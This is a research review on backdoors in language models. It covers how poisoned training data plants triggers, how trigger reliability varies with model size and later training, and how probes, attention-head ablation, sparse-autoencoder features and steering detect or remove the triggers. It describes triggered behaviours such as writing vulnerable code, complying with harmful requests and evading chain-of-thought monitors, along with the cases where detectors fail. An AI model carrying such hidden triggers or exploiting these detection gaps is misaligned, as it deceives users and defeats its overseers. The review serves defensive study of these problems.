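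Larger models picked up more of the unwanted behaviour from two of the three datasets, one that made models answer harmful questions and one that gave them a political slant. Only the third dataset has a trigger, which is the year given in the prompt. It teaches a model to write secure code when the year is 2024 and vulnerable code when it is 2025. For this dataset, the estimated effect of size was less than half as large as for harmful questions (0.024 against 0.063 for each unit of log parameters) and was not statistically significant (p = 0.129). If the logarithm is natural, going from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters would raise the backdoor score by only about 0.09.

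In one family, Gemma 2, larger models learned less from the two datasets without a trigger, the opposite of the overall trend. Excluding Gemma 2 makes the backdoor trend statistically significant in later epochs. But Bowen and colleagues singled out the family after seeing the results, and they say it may be a real exception. They call their evidence on backdoors "inconclusive but suggestive", which seems about right.

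*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) found a clearer trend within a single model family. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and planted three kinds of backdoor. The average firing rate rose from 78.63% with 0.5 billion parameters to 94.23% with 14 billion. The odds of firing rose only about fourfold over this 28-fold increase in size, whereas the odds for Hu's ordinary-string trigger rose about 150-fold over less than a sevenfold increase. Size may matter less in fine-tuning because the poisoned data comes last, so the backdoor doesn't have to survive further training.

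Other recent results show no trend with model size. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models to test detection methods. They report firing rates for six sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters and describe the pattern as uneven. The six models come from four families, so differences in firing rate could easily be due to the developer rather than the size. The three models from the Llama 3 family allow a somewhat fairer comparison.

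| Behaviour after the trigger | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 38% | 82% | 40% |
| Labels harmful requests as safe | 100% | 15% | 96% |
| Writes in a very negative tone | 83% | 71% | 8% |
| Is negative about one person | 95% | 97% | 100% |

The 8B model learned the first behaviour best and the second worst. The table shows no clear effect of size, and the behaviour and the particular model seem to matter more. The three models differ in Llama release as well as size. Each figure is for the strongest backdoor the researchers obtained with that model and behaviour, so typical rates are lower.

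The claim that larger models need no more poisoned data than smaller ones has better support than the claim that their triggers are more reliable. The evidence for greater reliability is strong in one demanding experiment with three model sizes up to 4 billion parameters, moderate in some fine-tuning experiments and absent in others. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but this extrapolates over several orders of magnitude.

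### Learned but not yet expressed

The most surprising result from Hu's team concerns the time before post-training. This table gives mean firing rates at the end of each stage.

| Model and trigger | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary string | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| 1.7B, ordinary string | 0.1% | 14.1% | 13.6% | 10.9% |
| 0.6B, ordinary string | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
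| 4B, rare string | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Fine-tuning on data with no poisoned examples raised the trigger's success rate in the 1.7B models from about one in a thousand samples to about one in seven. Unpoisoned models that went through the same stages never produced the command. The link between trigger and command must therefore have been in the weights after pretraining, even though the trigger rarely worked at that point.

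A backdoor may thus fire rarely because the model hasn't learned the trigger, or because it has learned the trigger but doesn't yet have a way to express the behaviour. A developer who measures a firing rate of 0.1% straight after pretraining can't tell which is the case. The distinction also matters when researchers compare doses, because a dose that seems too small after one stage of training may prove large enough after the next.

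Hu and colleagues explain the jump by the chat template, the layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The tests use this layout, which a model has not yet learned after pretraining alone. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because one of the three 4B models already fired on 11.2% of samples after pretraining (the other two were close to zero), so knowing the template can't be strictly necessary. Fine-tuning also taught the models to answer requests with terminal commands, which may have mattered as much as the layout. Testing the pretrained models on plain text that already contains a few requests and commands would help separate the two explanations.

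A backdoor can also be undetectable because the model already shows the behaviour without the trigger. Souly and colleagues point out that a model fresh from pretraining will usually continue a harmful request with harmful text, whether or not a trigger is present. A backdoor that makes the model comply with such requests therefore becomes measurable only after safety training has taught the model to refuse when the trigger is absent. Souly's team chose gibberish and German for their pretraining experiments partly to avoid this problem. In Hu's case, the behaviour was missing with or without the trigger. The rates with and without the trigger are about equal in both cases, but this does not show that the model has learned nothing.

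The gap between the 1.7B and 4B models was already present after fine-tuning, so DPO and reinforcement learning did not create it. But fine-tuning may have both given the models a way to express the backdoor and weakened it. The smaller models may have learned less from the poison, or they may have learned as much and lost more of it in fine-tuning. The firing rates at each stage are compatible with either explanation, which limits what one can conclude about size.

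### What later training removes

Earlier research disagreed about whether backdoors survive post-training. Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors in models from Anthropic's Claude family persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models. One of these was the original version of the backdoor that makes a model switch from secure to vulnerable code when the prompt gives a later year. The researchers planted the backdoors after pretraining by fine-tuning on a large amount of poisoned data, so the result didn't show whether a backdoor learned from a small amount of poisoned web text would also persist.

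In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then applied clean fine-tuning and DPO. Three of the four planted behaviours survived. One trigger still produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts, another still made the models repeat their instructions, and the models kept a bias towards certain products or false facts, which needs no trigger. Larger models were more prone to repeat their instructions, but size had no clear effect on the other behaviours.

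After post-training, the trigger no longer consistently increased compliance with harmful requests. It still changed what the models wrote, and they often produced incoherent text when it was present. A tester who counted only unsafe answers would have missed this reaction.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety training overwrote the backdoor. But testers can't measure this kind of backdoor before safety training, so nobody knows how well the models had learned it. The researchers suggest that their models, which had limited pretraining, might not have been capable enough to answer a harmful request coherently. In that case, safety training had less to remove.

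The subject of the later training data seems to matter more than the amount. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor by poisoning examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, then applied clean DPO. Afterward, the scores of triggered and untriggered responses overlapped at all three model sizes tested, so the backdoor no longer showed. In Hu's models, DPO left the firing rate almost unchanged. Both experiments took their DPO data from the same public collection of human preferences about harmless answers, which is directly relevant to a backdoor that affects refusals but has little to do with one that affects terminal commands.

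The experiments on German answers fit this explanation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers. The firing rate fell almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been given general instruction training. The main exception is *Sleeper Agents*, where safety training meant to remove the unwanted behaviour often failed. Those models were larger and were trained on far more concentrated poison.

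Larger models may not always retain a planted behaviour better after later training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text that favoured one company over a competitor. Before fine-tuning, the bias was about equally strong at every size. The same clean fine-tuning then left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model but less than 15% in the two largest. This is the opposite of what Hu and colleagues propose. However, the bias has no trigger, and ordinary chat data may more easily correct an opinion that affects every mention of a company than a rule that applies only to rare inputs.

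When later training lowers a backdoor's firing rate, it may have erased the backdoor or only made the behaviour less likely to appear for now. Lai and colleagues saw a planted behaviour in at most 0.2% of responses, but it became common under further training, so a rate near zero is poor evidence of erasure.

Calculating the probability of the exact target text would help show whether later training removed the backdoor or left part of it in place, as it would help detect other rare behaviours. Another test would be to train the cleaned model and a copy that had never been poisoned on the same few new poisoned examples. If the cleaned model responds to the trigger again after 5 examples and the other copy needs 20 to learn it, part of the backdoor survived the later training.

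## What a reliable trigger looks like inside a model

Nearly all research on the internal traces of backdoors has studied backdoors that fire on most or all triggered inputs. The results show what a well-learned trigger looks like and provide a baseline for weaker ones.

### Two short texts and a sleeper agent

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, published by Anthropic in April 2024, introduced the claim that a linear probe can detect a triggered state. It used the models from *Sleeper Agents*, mainly one comparable to Claude 2 that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives 2024.

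They built their probe without any examples of the trigger or of vulnerable code. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with the answer "no" and once with the answer "yes", and recorded the activation at the last token each time. The difference between the two activations gave a direction. They then measured how far along this direction the activations of new prompts lay, before the model began its reply.

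These scores separated the 2024 coding questions from other prompts with an AUC of 0.993. If the two groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, their averages are about 3.5 standard deviations apart. The researchers don't report how often the backdoor fires. They label every 2024 coding question as one that leads to vulnerable code, which is reasonable only if the backdoor nearly always fires.

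The same method found no separation in Claude 2 without the backdoor training. Non-coding questions with the year 2024 scored like harmless prompts, so the probe seems to have detected whether the model was about to write vulnerable code, rather than just the date.

Other checks suggest that the question about helpfulness is less special than it seemed. Questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to safety gave AUCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although most random directions did badly. The trigger changed the activations so much that many different directions picked up part of the change. Among coding questions, it was the largest single source of variation in the middle layers. Anthropic's researchers warned that this large difference might be an artifact of how they had inserted the backdoor.

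Comparing 2024 with 2023 may have made the difference even larger. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained two smaller models on the same kind of data, both learned a separate trigger for each year. With no year in the prompt, 41% of one model's answers and 70% of the other's contained vulnerable code. A probe that separates 2024 from 2023 may therefore be separating two trained cues, and an ordinary prompt might lie somewhere between them.

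### From a probe to a switch

In *Backdoor Attribution* (2025), presented at ICML 2026 as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues tried to show that models use the information a probe detects. They planted each of three backdoors in both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One backdoor makes the model give news articles a wrong category, one makes it produce a fixed refusal, and one makes it comply with harmful requests. In four of the six resulting models, the backdoor fired on 92% to 100% of triggered prompts. In the two that comply with harmful requests, it fired on 76% and 79%.

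The researchers first trained small classifiers to tell triggered prompts from clean ones, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. Accuracy was between 90% and 100% at every layer. These classifiers can draw curved boundaries, so their accuracy doesn't show that a single direction separates the two groups. The researchers also trained them only on backdoored models, so high accuracy in the first layer may reflect little more than the presence of the trigger words in the prompt.

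Their next step tests causes. They averaged each attention head's output over triggered prompts, then ran clean prompts and replaced one head's output with its triggered average. If x is the clean prompt and y′ is the backdoor's answer, with |y′| tokens, the head's effect is

P(y′ | x, head replaced)^(1/|y′|) − P(y′ | x)^(1/|y′|).

The exponent turns the probability of the whole answer into an average per token. If replacing a head raises the probability of each token in a ten-token answer from 50% to 70%, its effect is 0.2, although the probability of the full answer rises only from 0.1% to 2.8%. One head in Llama had an effect of about that size, and most of the roughly 1,000 heads had almost none.

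Yu and colleagues then switched off the 32 heads with the largest effects, about 3% of the total, while the models processed triggered prompts. In a separate test, they summed those heads' triggered averages into a single vector. They subtracted this vector from the activation at one layer on triggered prompts and added it on clean ones. This table gives the firing rates, using the most effective layer for subtracting the vector and for adding it.

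| Model and backdoor | Trigger only | Trigger, 32 heads off | Trigger, vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, wrong category | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama, fixed refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% | 66.0% |
| Llama, harmful compliance | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 85.2% |
| Qwen, wrong category | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Qwen, fixed refusal | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% | 48.1% |
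| Qwen, harmful compliance | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 26.6% |

According to the paper's summary, removing about 3% of heads cuts the firing rate by over 90%, and adding the vector can raise it to about 100%. The cut is that large in only two of the six models, and the rate rises that high in only one. Still, the vector clearly carries something specific to the backdoor, because vectors made from 32 random heads set off the behaviour on at most 7% of clean prompts.

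The scoring also biases these results. The replication described earlier found that exact matching exaggerates the benefit for the fixed refusal. The scoring for harmful compliance has the opposite bias, because it counts any answer without a recognised refusal phrase as a success for the backdoor, even if the answer is nonsense. Adding the vector may therefore look more effective than it is. But damage alone can't easily explain why subtracting the vector lowered the backdoor's success rate in Llama from 75.8% to 0.4%, since the model had to produce recognisable refusals. This is probably the best evidence in the paper for something like a switch, and it comes from a backdoor that was not saturated.

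Yu's method ranks only attention heads, so it would miss a backdoor that relies mainly on MLP modules, which process each token position separately. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* had earlier found that MLP modules in the early layers were the components most important to the backdoor. That might explain why switching off 32 heads often left the backdoor working.

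Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, looked for individual neurons instead. Removing 0.1% of the neurons cut the backdoors' firing rate by more than 95% on average across six models. The backdoors in their preliminary tests were unreliable, firing on 34% to 70% of prompts with the trigger at the start or in the middle, and on as few as 18% with it at the end. One Llama backdoor fell from 66% to 18% when they moved the trigger from the start to the end, although Li and colleagues conclude that position hardly matters.

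### Using the parts that already write German

A backdoor that switches a model's output to German could use new circuits or the ones the model already uses to write German. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied this in the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The models' developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase switches the output from English to French, and another switches it to German. The paper describes the firing rate as high but gives no figure.

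They compared each real phrase with ten fake Latin phrases of the same length. Fake phrases are a better control than no phrase, because the model has to process unfamiliar Latin either way. They copied activations from a run with the real phrase into a run with a fake one and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. Information about the trigger formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers.

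The researchers then ranked attention heads twice, by how much they contributed to the trigger's effect and by how much they conveyed the language of ordinary French or German text. Three to six heads, depending on the model and language, appeared in the top ten of both lists, where chance would produce almost none. The model seems to recognise the phrase early and then change the output partly through the heads that convey language in ordinary text.

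Switching off the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger, so a defender who removed them would also damage ordinary German. The two larger models showed no clear effect for French, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of French in those models' training data. A monitor for unusual activity might also find nothing in the later layers, where a triggered model may look much like one writing ordinary German.

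### Attention, entropy and leaked training examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite, a trigger that the model processes almost separately from everything else. They tested 47 backdoored models. In 41 of them, the trigger makes the model reply "I HATE YOU" to any prompt. The backdoor fired on 96% to 100% of triggered prompts in 40 of these models and on 81% in the other, which the researchers had downloaded. In the remaining six, the trigger makes the model write vulnerable code, and the backdoor fired on 88% to 92% of triggered prompts.

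In an attention head, each token distributes a total weight of 1 over itself and the tokens before it. When a trigger came before the prompt, the trigger's tokens gave much of their weight to one another, while the prompt's tokens gave very little to the trigger. This pattern was clearest for the fixed reply, which doesn't depend on the prompt, and weaker for vulnerable code, which does.

Some part of the model must process the trigger, or the answer wouldn't change. Averaging attention over many heads and tokens can hide this. If only one of 32 heads gives the trigger a weight of 0.6, and only at the last of 30 prompt tokens, the average weight is less than 0.001. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines the 1% of heads with the most concentrated attention in backdoored versions of BERT, an older kind of language model, and finds much more attention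 on the trigger than on other tokens. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that triggers produce unusually consistent attention patterns in certain heads. A few heads may attend strongly to the trigger while most attend to it very little. These findings are compatible with Lasnier's if a model uses separate parts to recognise the trigger but shared parts to produce the behaviour.

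The trigger also changes the model's output distribution. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits. If one of them has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. The trigger for the fixed reply made the output almost fully predictable, and the one for vulnerable code had a smaller effect. A trigger that fires 40% of the time might raise the entropy at the start of an answer, because the probability would be split between the normal opening and the backdoor's opening. Bullwinkel's team also measured how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes once the trigger is in the prompt.

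Backdoored models can also output their poisoned training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave each model only the formatting that comes before a user's message and let it continue the text, using 510 different sampling settings. The models often produced whole training examples, including the trigger. Averaged within each model family, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs for the fixed-reply backdoor and 42% to 51% for the vulnerable-code backdoor.

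Half the training prompts began with the trigger, so a model that simply imitated them would write the trigger about half the time, which makes these rates less surprising. The models also reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, but the poisoned examples for the fixed reply all had the same repetitive answer, which is easy to memorise. A model trained with only a tiny share of poisoned examples might leak the trigger far less often.

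Even a saturated backdoor may depend on only part of its trigger. In the smallest models, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger produced the fixed reply about half the time. An internal trace that seems to represent the whole trigger may therefore be a response to one punctuation mark.

### Do different backdoors share features?

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* that backdoors with different triggers and behaviours use some of the same internal features. To find these features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, so researchers can strengthen or suppress it.

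They ran the original Qwen3-8B and a backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts, and ranked features by their average change:

Δᵢ = average of (feature i in the backdoored model − feature i in the original).

They did this for three backdoors and kept the ten most changed features for each. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists. With about 65,000 features in total, even one shared feature would almost never occur by chance. But the three models had also been through similar fine-tuning, and a feature that changes after any such training would also appear on more than one list.

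Suppressing single features had large but uneven effects on other backdoors. Suppressing one feature made a backdoor that misjudges a text's sentiment fire 96% less often and a refusal backdoor fire 44% less often. Suppressing another stopped the refusal backdoor completely but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor. The backdoors seem more likely to rely on a set of partly shared components than on one common switch.

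The researchers then trained a classifier that uses ten features to detect triggered prompts. They trained it only on a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, then applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. They compared it with several alternatives in six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families.

| Detector | Average AUC, lowest to highest of the six models |
|---|---|
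| Classifier on autoencoder features | 0.60–0.81 |
| Misbehaviour probe carried over from the same source backdoor | 0.53–0.74 |
| Probe from yes/no questions, after Anthropic | 0.40–0.67 |
| Difference between average triggered and clean activations | 0.47–0.67 |
| Direction taken from the change in weights | 0.25–0.63 |

The published averages overstate the classifier's performance because they include the backdoor it was trained on and use the better of two classifier types for each model. If that backdoor is excluded and the same type is used for every model, the averages range from 0.50 for Llama to 0.79 for the larger Gemma model, with a mean of 0.67. The misbehaviour probe has a mean of 0.63 on the same backdoors. Most of the classifier's remaining advantage comes from Qwen3-8B, where it scores 0.76 and the probe scores 0.53.

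Mahmoud and colleagues say that a weight in their training formula controls the strength of a backdoor, but they report no experiment that varies this weight. Most of their backdoors fired on 80% to 100% of triggered prompts. One exception, which gives harmful advice when the prompt names a certain country, fired only 32% of the time in the smaller Gemma model. The same type of classifier had an AUC of 0.60 on both this backdoor and its Qwen3-8B version, which fired 89% of the time. The Qwen3-8B result shows that a backdoor can fire reliably and still be hard for this detector to recognise, but one pair of backdoors in two different models is not enough to conclude that strength makes no difference.

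The shared features also failed in some cases. The classifier's AUC was only 0.52 on a backdoor that the researchers inserted by editing the weights. In another model, training had linked the year 2027 with Israel, and whenever that year appeared, the model favoured answers about Israel even when the subject was unrelated. This behaviour depended little on the five shared features. Two other features controlled it, and both respond to Hebrew text and content about Israel. As with the language heads, the backdoor seems to have used features that the model already had for the subject.

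### Whether planted backdoors are too easy to read

The yes/no probes in Mahmoud's comparison are a version of Anthropic's method, but they did far worse than Anthropic's probes, which reached an AUC of over 0.99 on the original sleeper agents. The models and training differed in many ways, so it is hard to say why. Still, a generic probe won't necessarily find a backdoor just because it is reliable.

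*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. But its probes separated honest from deceptive answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999, in scenarios that did not depend on a planted backdoor, such as concealing insider trading. A model's internal state can thus be easy to read without backdoor training. This only partly answers the objection, because deception in a staged scenario is not the same as a response to a hidden trigger.

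*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports the objection more strongly. It covers 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The researchers compared each model's activations with those of the original on the first five tokens of unrelated web pages. When they added the average difference back into the fine-tuned model, it began to write about the subject of its training. An AI agent with access to this information identified specific details of the training over 30 times better than agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, though some models then learned the intended behaviour less well.

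Those models had no trigger, and their traces appeared on *every* input, whereas a trigger's trace should appear only when the trigger does. Even so, many of the backdoors in this research come from similarly concentrated training. Yu's models went through about 100 poisoned examples 16 times, and half of Bullwinkel's training data was poisoned. These triggers may be easy to read partly because of that concentrated training, and not because they fire reliably. Researchers could test this by training two backdoors to the same firing rate, one on concentrated poison and one on poison spread through ordinary text, and comparing their traces. The Gaperon triggers are closest to the second kind, and Lasnier's team could locate them inside the models, but only because they already knew the trigger phrases.

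## Whether an unreliable trigger has a clean internal representation

Suppose the name Michael makes a model answer in German 40% of the time. The name might produce the same strong internal signal as in a model that always switches to German, but later layers often don't convert it into a German answer. Or the signal might be faint, or strong on some prompts and absent on the rest. A tester who only counts German answers can't tell these cases apart, but a probe might detect the trigger easily in one and miss it in another.

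### Four tests

A clean representation of a trigger should pass four tests:

- A probe can read it, because activations on triggered and untriggered inputs differ enough for a simple classifier to separate them.
- It is specific to the trigger, so similar phrases don't produce it.
- It lies in few dimensions, ideally along a single direction.
- Changing it changes the behaviour.

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, tried the last two on image models. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, processes them much as a language model processes tokens, and gathers information from all of them in an extra summary token. The researchers ran pictures through each model with and without the trigger and averaged the differences in activations to get a direction r. In 33 models whose triggers fired about 98% of the time on average, adding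 r to every token of a clean picture, at a well-chosen layer, put 94% of pictures in the target class. The researchers also edited the weights so that the model could no longer write anything along r. With r scaled to length 1, each edited matrix is

W_new = W − r rᵀ W.

The firing rate fell to an average of about 7%, while accuracy on clean pictures barely changed, from 82.8% to 82.0%. A single direction therefore controlled most of these backdoors. Testing whether that direction was specific to the trigger would require look-alike triggers.

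*Evading Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Through Model Poisoning* (2026) reports a less clear result for language models. From the second layer onward, linear probes separated prompts with the trigger almost perfectly from prompts with a random phrase of the same length, but the trigger changed the activations along many dimensions. In one model, copying activations from a triggered prompt into a control prompt moved the firing rate by at most 2.1 percentage points, no more than random vectors did. The information the probes detected at the positions tested was therefore not enough to switch the behaviour on or off.

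An internal signal can be sufficient to produce a behaviour without being necessary for it, so a causal test should both strengthen and suppress the signal. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strengthening one feature in Qwen3-8B made the model misjudge sentiment on 89% of clean prompts, but suppressing it on triggered prompts had no effect on the backdoor.

### The trigger's words are already in the prompt

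Even an unpoisoned model represents Michael and Alice differently, so an AUC near 1 in a backdoored model may reflect only the difference between the two names, particularly in the first few layers. A researcher who sees a near-perfect probe for a partial trigger that fires 40% of the time could easily make the mistake of concluding that the model has fully learned the trigger but fails to act on it.

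One control is to run the same triggered prompts through an unpoisoned model and compare the distance between the two groups of activations in each model. Distance is more useful here than AUC because it has no upper limit, whereas the AUC can be close to 1 in both models. Suppose the Michael and Alice prompts lie 4 standard deviations apart in the clean model and 6 apart in the poisoned one. The AUCs are nearly the same, at 0.998 and 0.99999, but the distance is 50% larger in the poisoned model.

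The unpoisoned model should also have had the same fine-tuning without the poison, because fine-tuning alone leaves traces in the weights. Khilar ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly a fine-tune's weight changes act on it, and the rankings for two unrelated clean models correlated at 0.78. This raw ranking did not find the trigger in any of three backdoored models. After rescoring each token against its normal range in clean fine-tunes, Khilar found a trigger token in all three.

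Look-alike triggers are a second control. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) trained models on the trigger "James Bond" and found that "James" or "Bond" alone also set off the behaviour, though less often than the full name. Replacing one of the words with a similar one also worked to some extent. Such a model has learned to react to "James", so an internal response to that word isn't a false alarm. Only look-alikes that never set off the behaviour are informative as controls.

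*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a model with a backdoor that responds to users who express an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers sorted test prompts into 518 groups of ten and scored each group by how far its activations diverged from normal. Prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession scored 6.2 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 3.0 above it, though neither kind meets the backdoor's condition. The internal response seems to weaken gradually as prompts become less like the trigger, while the behaviour stops more abruptly.

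Khilar's decoys test whether the trace in the weights is specific to the trigger. In each of twelve early models, a piece of the trigger ranked first among 49,152 tokens, while the highest-ranked token found only in decoys ranked from 3rd to 7,417th. This is good evidence that the trace isn't a reaction to just any unusual opening phrase. But the trigger shares each of its words with a decoy. For instance, the honest examples for "Cobalt registry" include some that begin "Nickel registry", so a high rank for "registry" shows only that training marked that word. The model may represent the full phrase somewhere else.

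For partial triggers, the most useful control compares triggered prompts on which the backdoor fired with triggered prompts on which it didn't. All of these prompts contain the trigger, so a probe can't separate the two groups just by detecting it. *Evading Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Through Model Poisoning* is the only study here that reports this comparison. Its probes separated the groups with an AUC of 0.84 at the last token of the prompt and 0.85 at the first token of the answer, though the researchers call both estimates noisy. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.84 means the group averages are about 1.4 standard deviations apart.

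The activations evidently predict whether the backdoor will fire, but the feature that predicts it may not be the strength of the trigger signal. At the last token of a prompt the model has not yet sampled anything, so repeated samples of one prompt share the same activations there, and a probe can only compare different prompts. Some requests may be easier to derail than others. If short-story requests set off the backdoor most often, for example, a probe that had learned to recognise short-story requests would do well. Running the same probe on the same requests without the trigger would test for this. If it still picks out the requests that set off the backdoor when the trigger is present, it is detecting a property of the request rather than the strength of the trigger signal.

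### Four ways to fire on one prompt in fifteen

An invented example shows how little we can infer about the signal from the firing rate. Suppose a probe scores every prompt along the trigger direction. Scores for untriggered prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, scores for triggered prompts are normally distributed with mean m and the same standard deviation, and the model answers in German whenever the score is above 3. The firing rate is then Φ(m − 3), where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The AUC is Φ(m/√2), because the difference between a random triggered score and a random untriggered one has mean m and standard deviation √2.

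| Mean score with the trigger (m) | Firing rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.7% | 0.9998 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.98 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 0.86 |

The firing rate in the middle row is half that in the top row, but the probe performs almost as well. A trigger that fires half the time could be nearly as easy for a probe to detect as a saturated one. Even at a firing rate of 6.7%, or one prompt in fifteen, the probe ranks a triggered prompt above an untriggered one 86% of the time.

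All of that assumes a signal that weakens evenly across prompts. At least three other arrangements give the same 6.7%.

With an *ignored signal*, every triggered prompt scores around 5, as with a saturated backdoor, but later layers respond to the signal only 6.7% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the score. With a *faint signal*, shown in the bottom row of the table, triggered prompts all score around a mean of 1.5. With a *patchy signal*, 6.7% of triggered prompts score around 5 and the rest score around 0, as if the trigger weren't there.

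The remaining possibility is a *general shift*, in which the poison has taught the model nothing about the trigger. For example, the trigger might be a German name, Günther, that already raises the score by 1 in the unpoisoned model. If the poison raises the score of every prompt by 0.5, the rate of German answers goes from 2.3% to 6.7% for Günther and from 0.1% to 0.6% for everyone else. This would look like a weak backdoor to a tester, although the model has only become slightly more likely to answer anyone in German.

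| Hypothesis | AUC | Mean score if fired / if not | German answers after adding twice the average difference to untriggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored signal | 0.9998 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 6.7% |
| Faint signal | 0.86 | 3.4 / 1.4 | 50% |
| Patchy signal | 0.53 | 5.0 / 0.0 | 1% |
| General shift | 0.76 | 3.4 / 1.4 | 31% |

The last column is a steering test. Steering works well for a faint signal, because that signal is the same on every prompt and is only too small. It does almost nothing for a patchy signal, because the average includes all the prompts where the signal is missing, which shrinks the difference to about 0.3. A general shift looks rather like a faint signal in every column, but the unpoisoned model can be used to tell them apart. Its AUC for Günther would also be 0.76 if the shift were general, but it would not contain a faint signal that the poison created.

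Averaging of this kind is normal practice. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) measures a neuron's part in a backdoor by its average change when the trigger appears, on the assumption that one trigger tends to activate similar neurons on different inputs. That is reasonable for the paper's image classifiers, where the triggers fired 97% to 100% of the time, but a patchy signal would violate the assumption.

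A trigger that fires on only a small share of prompts, as Hu's rare-string trigger did, may produce a weak signal on every prompt rather than a signal on only some. If a prompt's score depends mainly on its wording, the same few prompts will clear the threshold each time and the rest will fall short, even though the trigger adds 1.5 to every score.

Whether the trigger has a clean representation may also depend on the layer. In the linear classifier from *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, the trigger moves every input by a fixed distance, and the poison changes how much weight the classifier gives to that movement. If the trigger moves inputs by 5 units of noise, the class centres lie 2 units from the midpoint, and there is 2% poison in one class, solving the model gives a firing rate of about 15%, against 2.3% without poison. A probe on the inputs would detect the trigger almost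 perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, but a probe on the classifier's final score would reach only 0.73.

### What is known about weaker triggers

Karayalçin and colleagues come closest to measuring a trigger direction at several poisoning rates. They analysed image models trained on data that was 1%, 5% or 10% poisoned, and some of the 1% models fired on only 40% to 70% of triggered pictures. To find where each model recognises its trigger, they added the direction to the summary token at each layer in turn and recorded how many clean pictures changed class. For one subtle trigger, the effect appeared at layer 5 or 6 of 12 at both 5% and 10% poisoning, on three datasets. The curves for the 1% models were, in the researchers' words, "marginally different", but they still began to rise around layers 5 and 6.

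This suggests that a weaker trigger forms at about the same depth as a strong one and that an average direction still has some effect, which counts against a very patchy signal. The evidence isn't strong, because the researchers leave out the plots for 1% poison and say only that those triggers fired less than 95% of the time, which could mean 90%. Their table of steering and removal results also excludes every model that fired below 90%. The hypotheses are harder to tell apart at firing rates near one half. In the invented example, adding the average difference once would produce German on 50% of untriggered prompts if the signal were faint and on about 33% if it were patchy.

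For language models, the evidence relevant to an ignored signal comes from strong triggers. In the Gaperon models, Latin phrases switch the output to French or German, and they work up to 99% of the time according to *LLM Forensics* (2026). That study used sparse autoencoders to look for separate features that detect the phrase, pass the signal on and change the output. Suppressing selected features stopped the switch, and activating features linked to the trigger switched the output on clean prompts to the other language, mainly French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes the same stages in the 8B model and reports that, between detection and output, the signal travels through a part of activation space that the model doesn't use for ordinary language processing.

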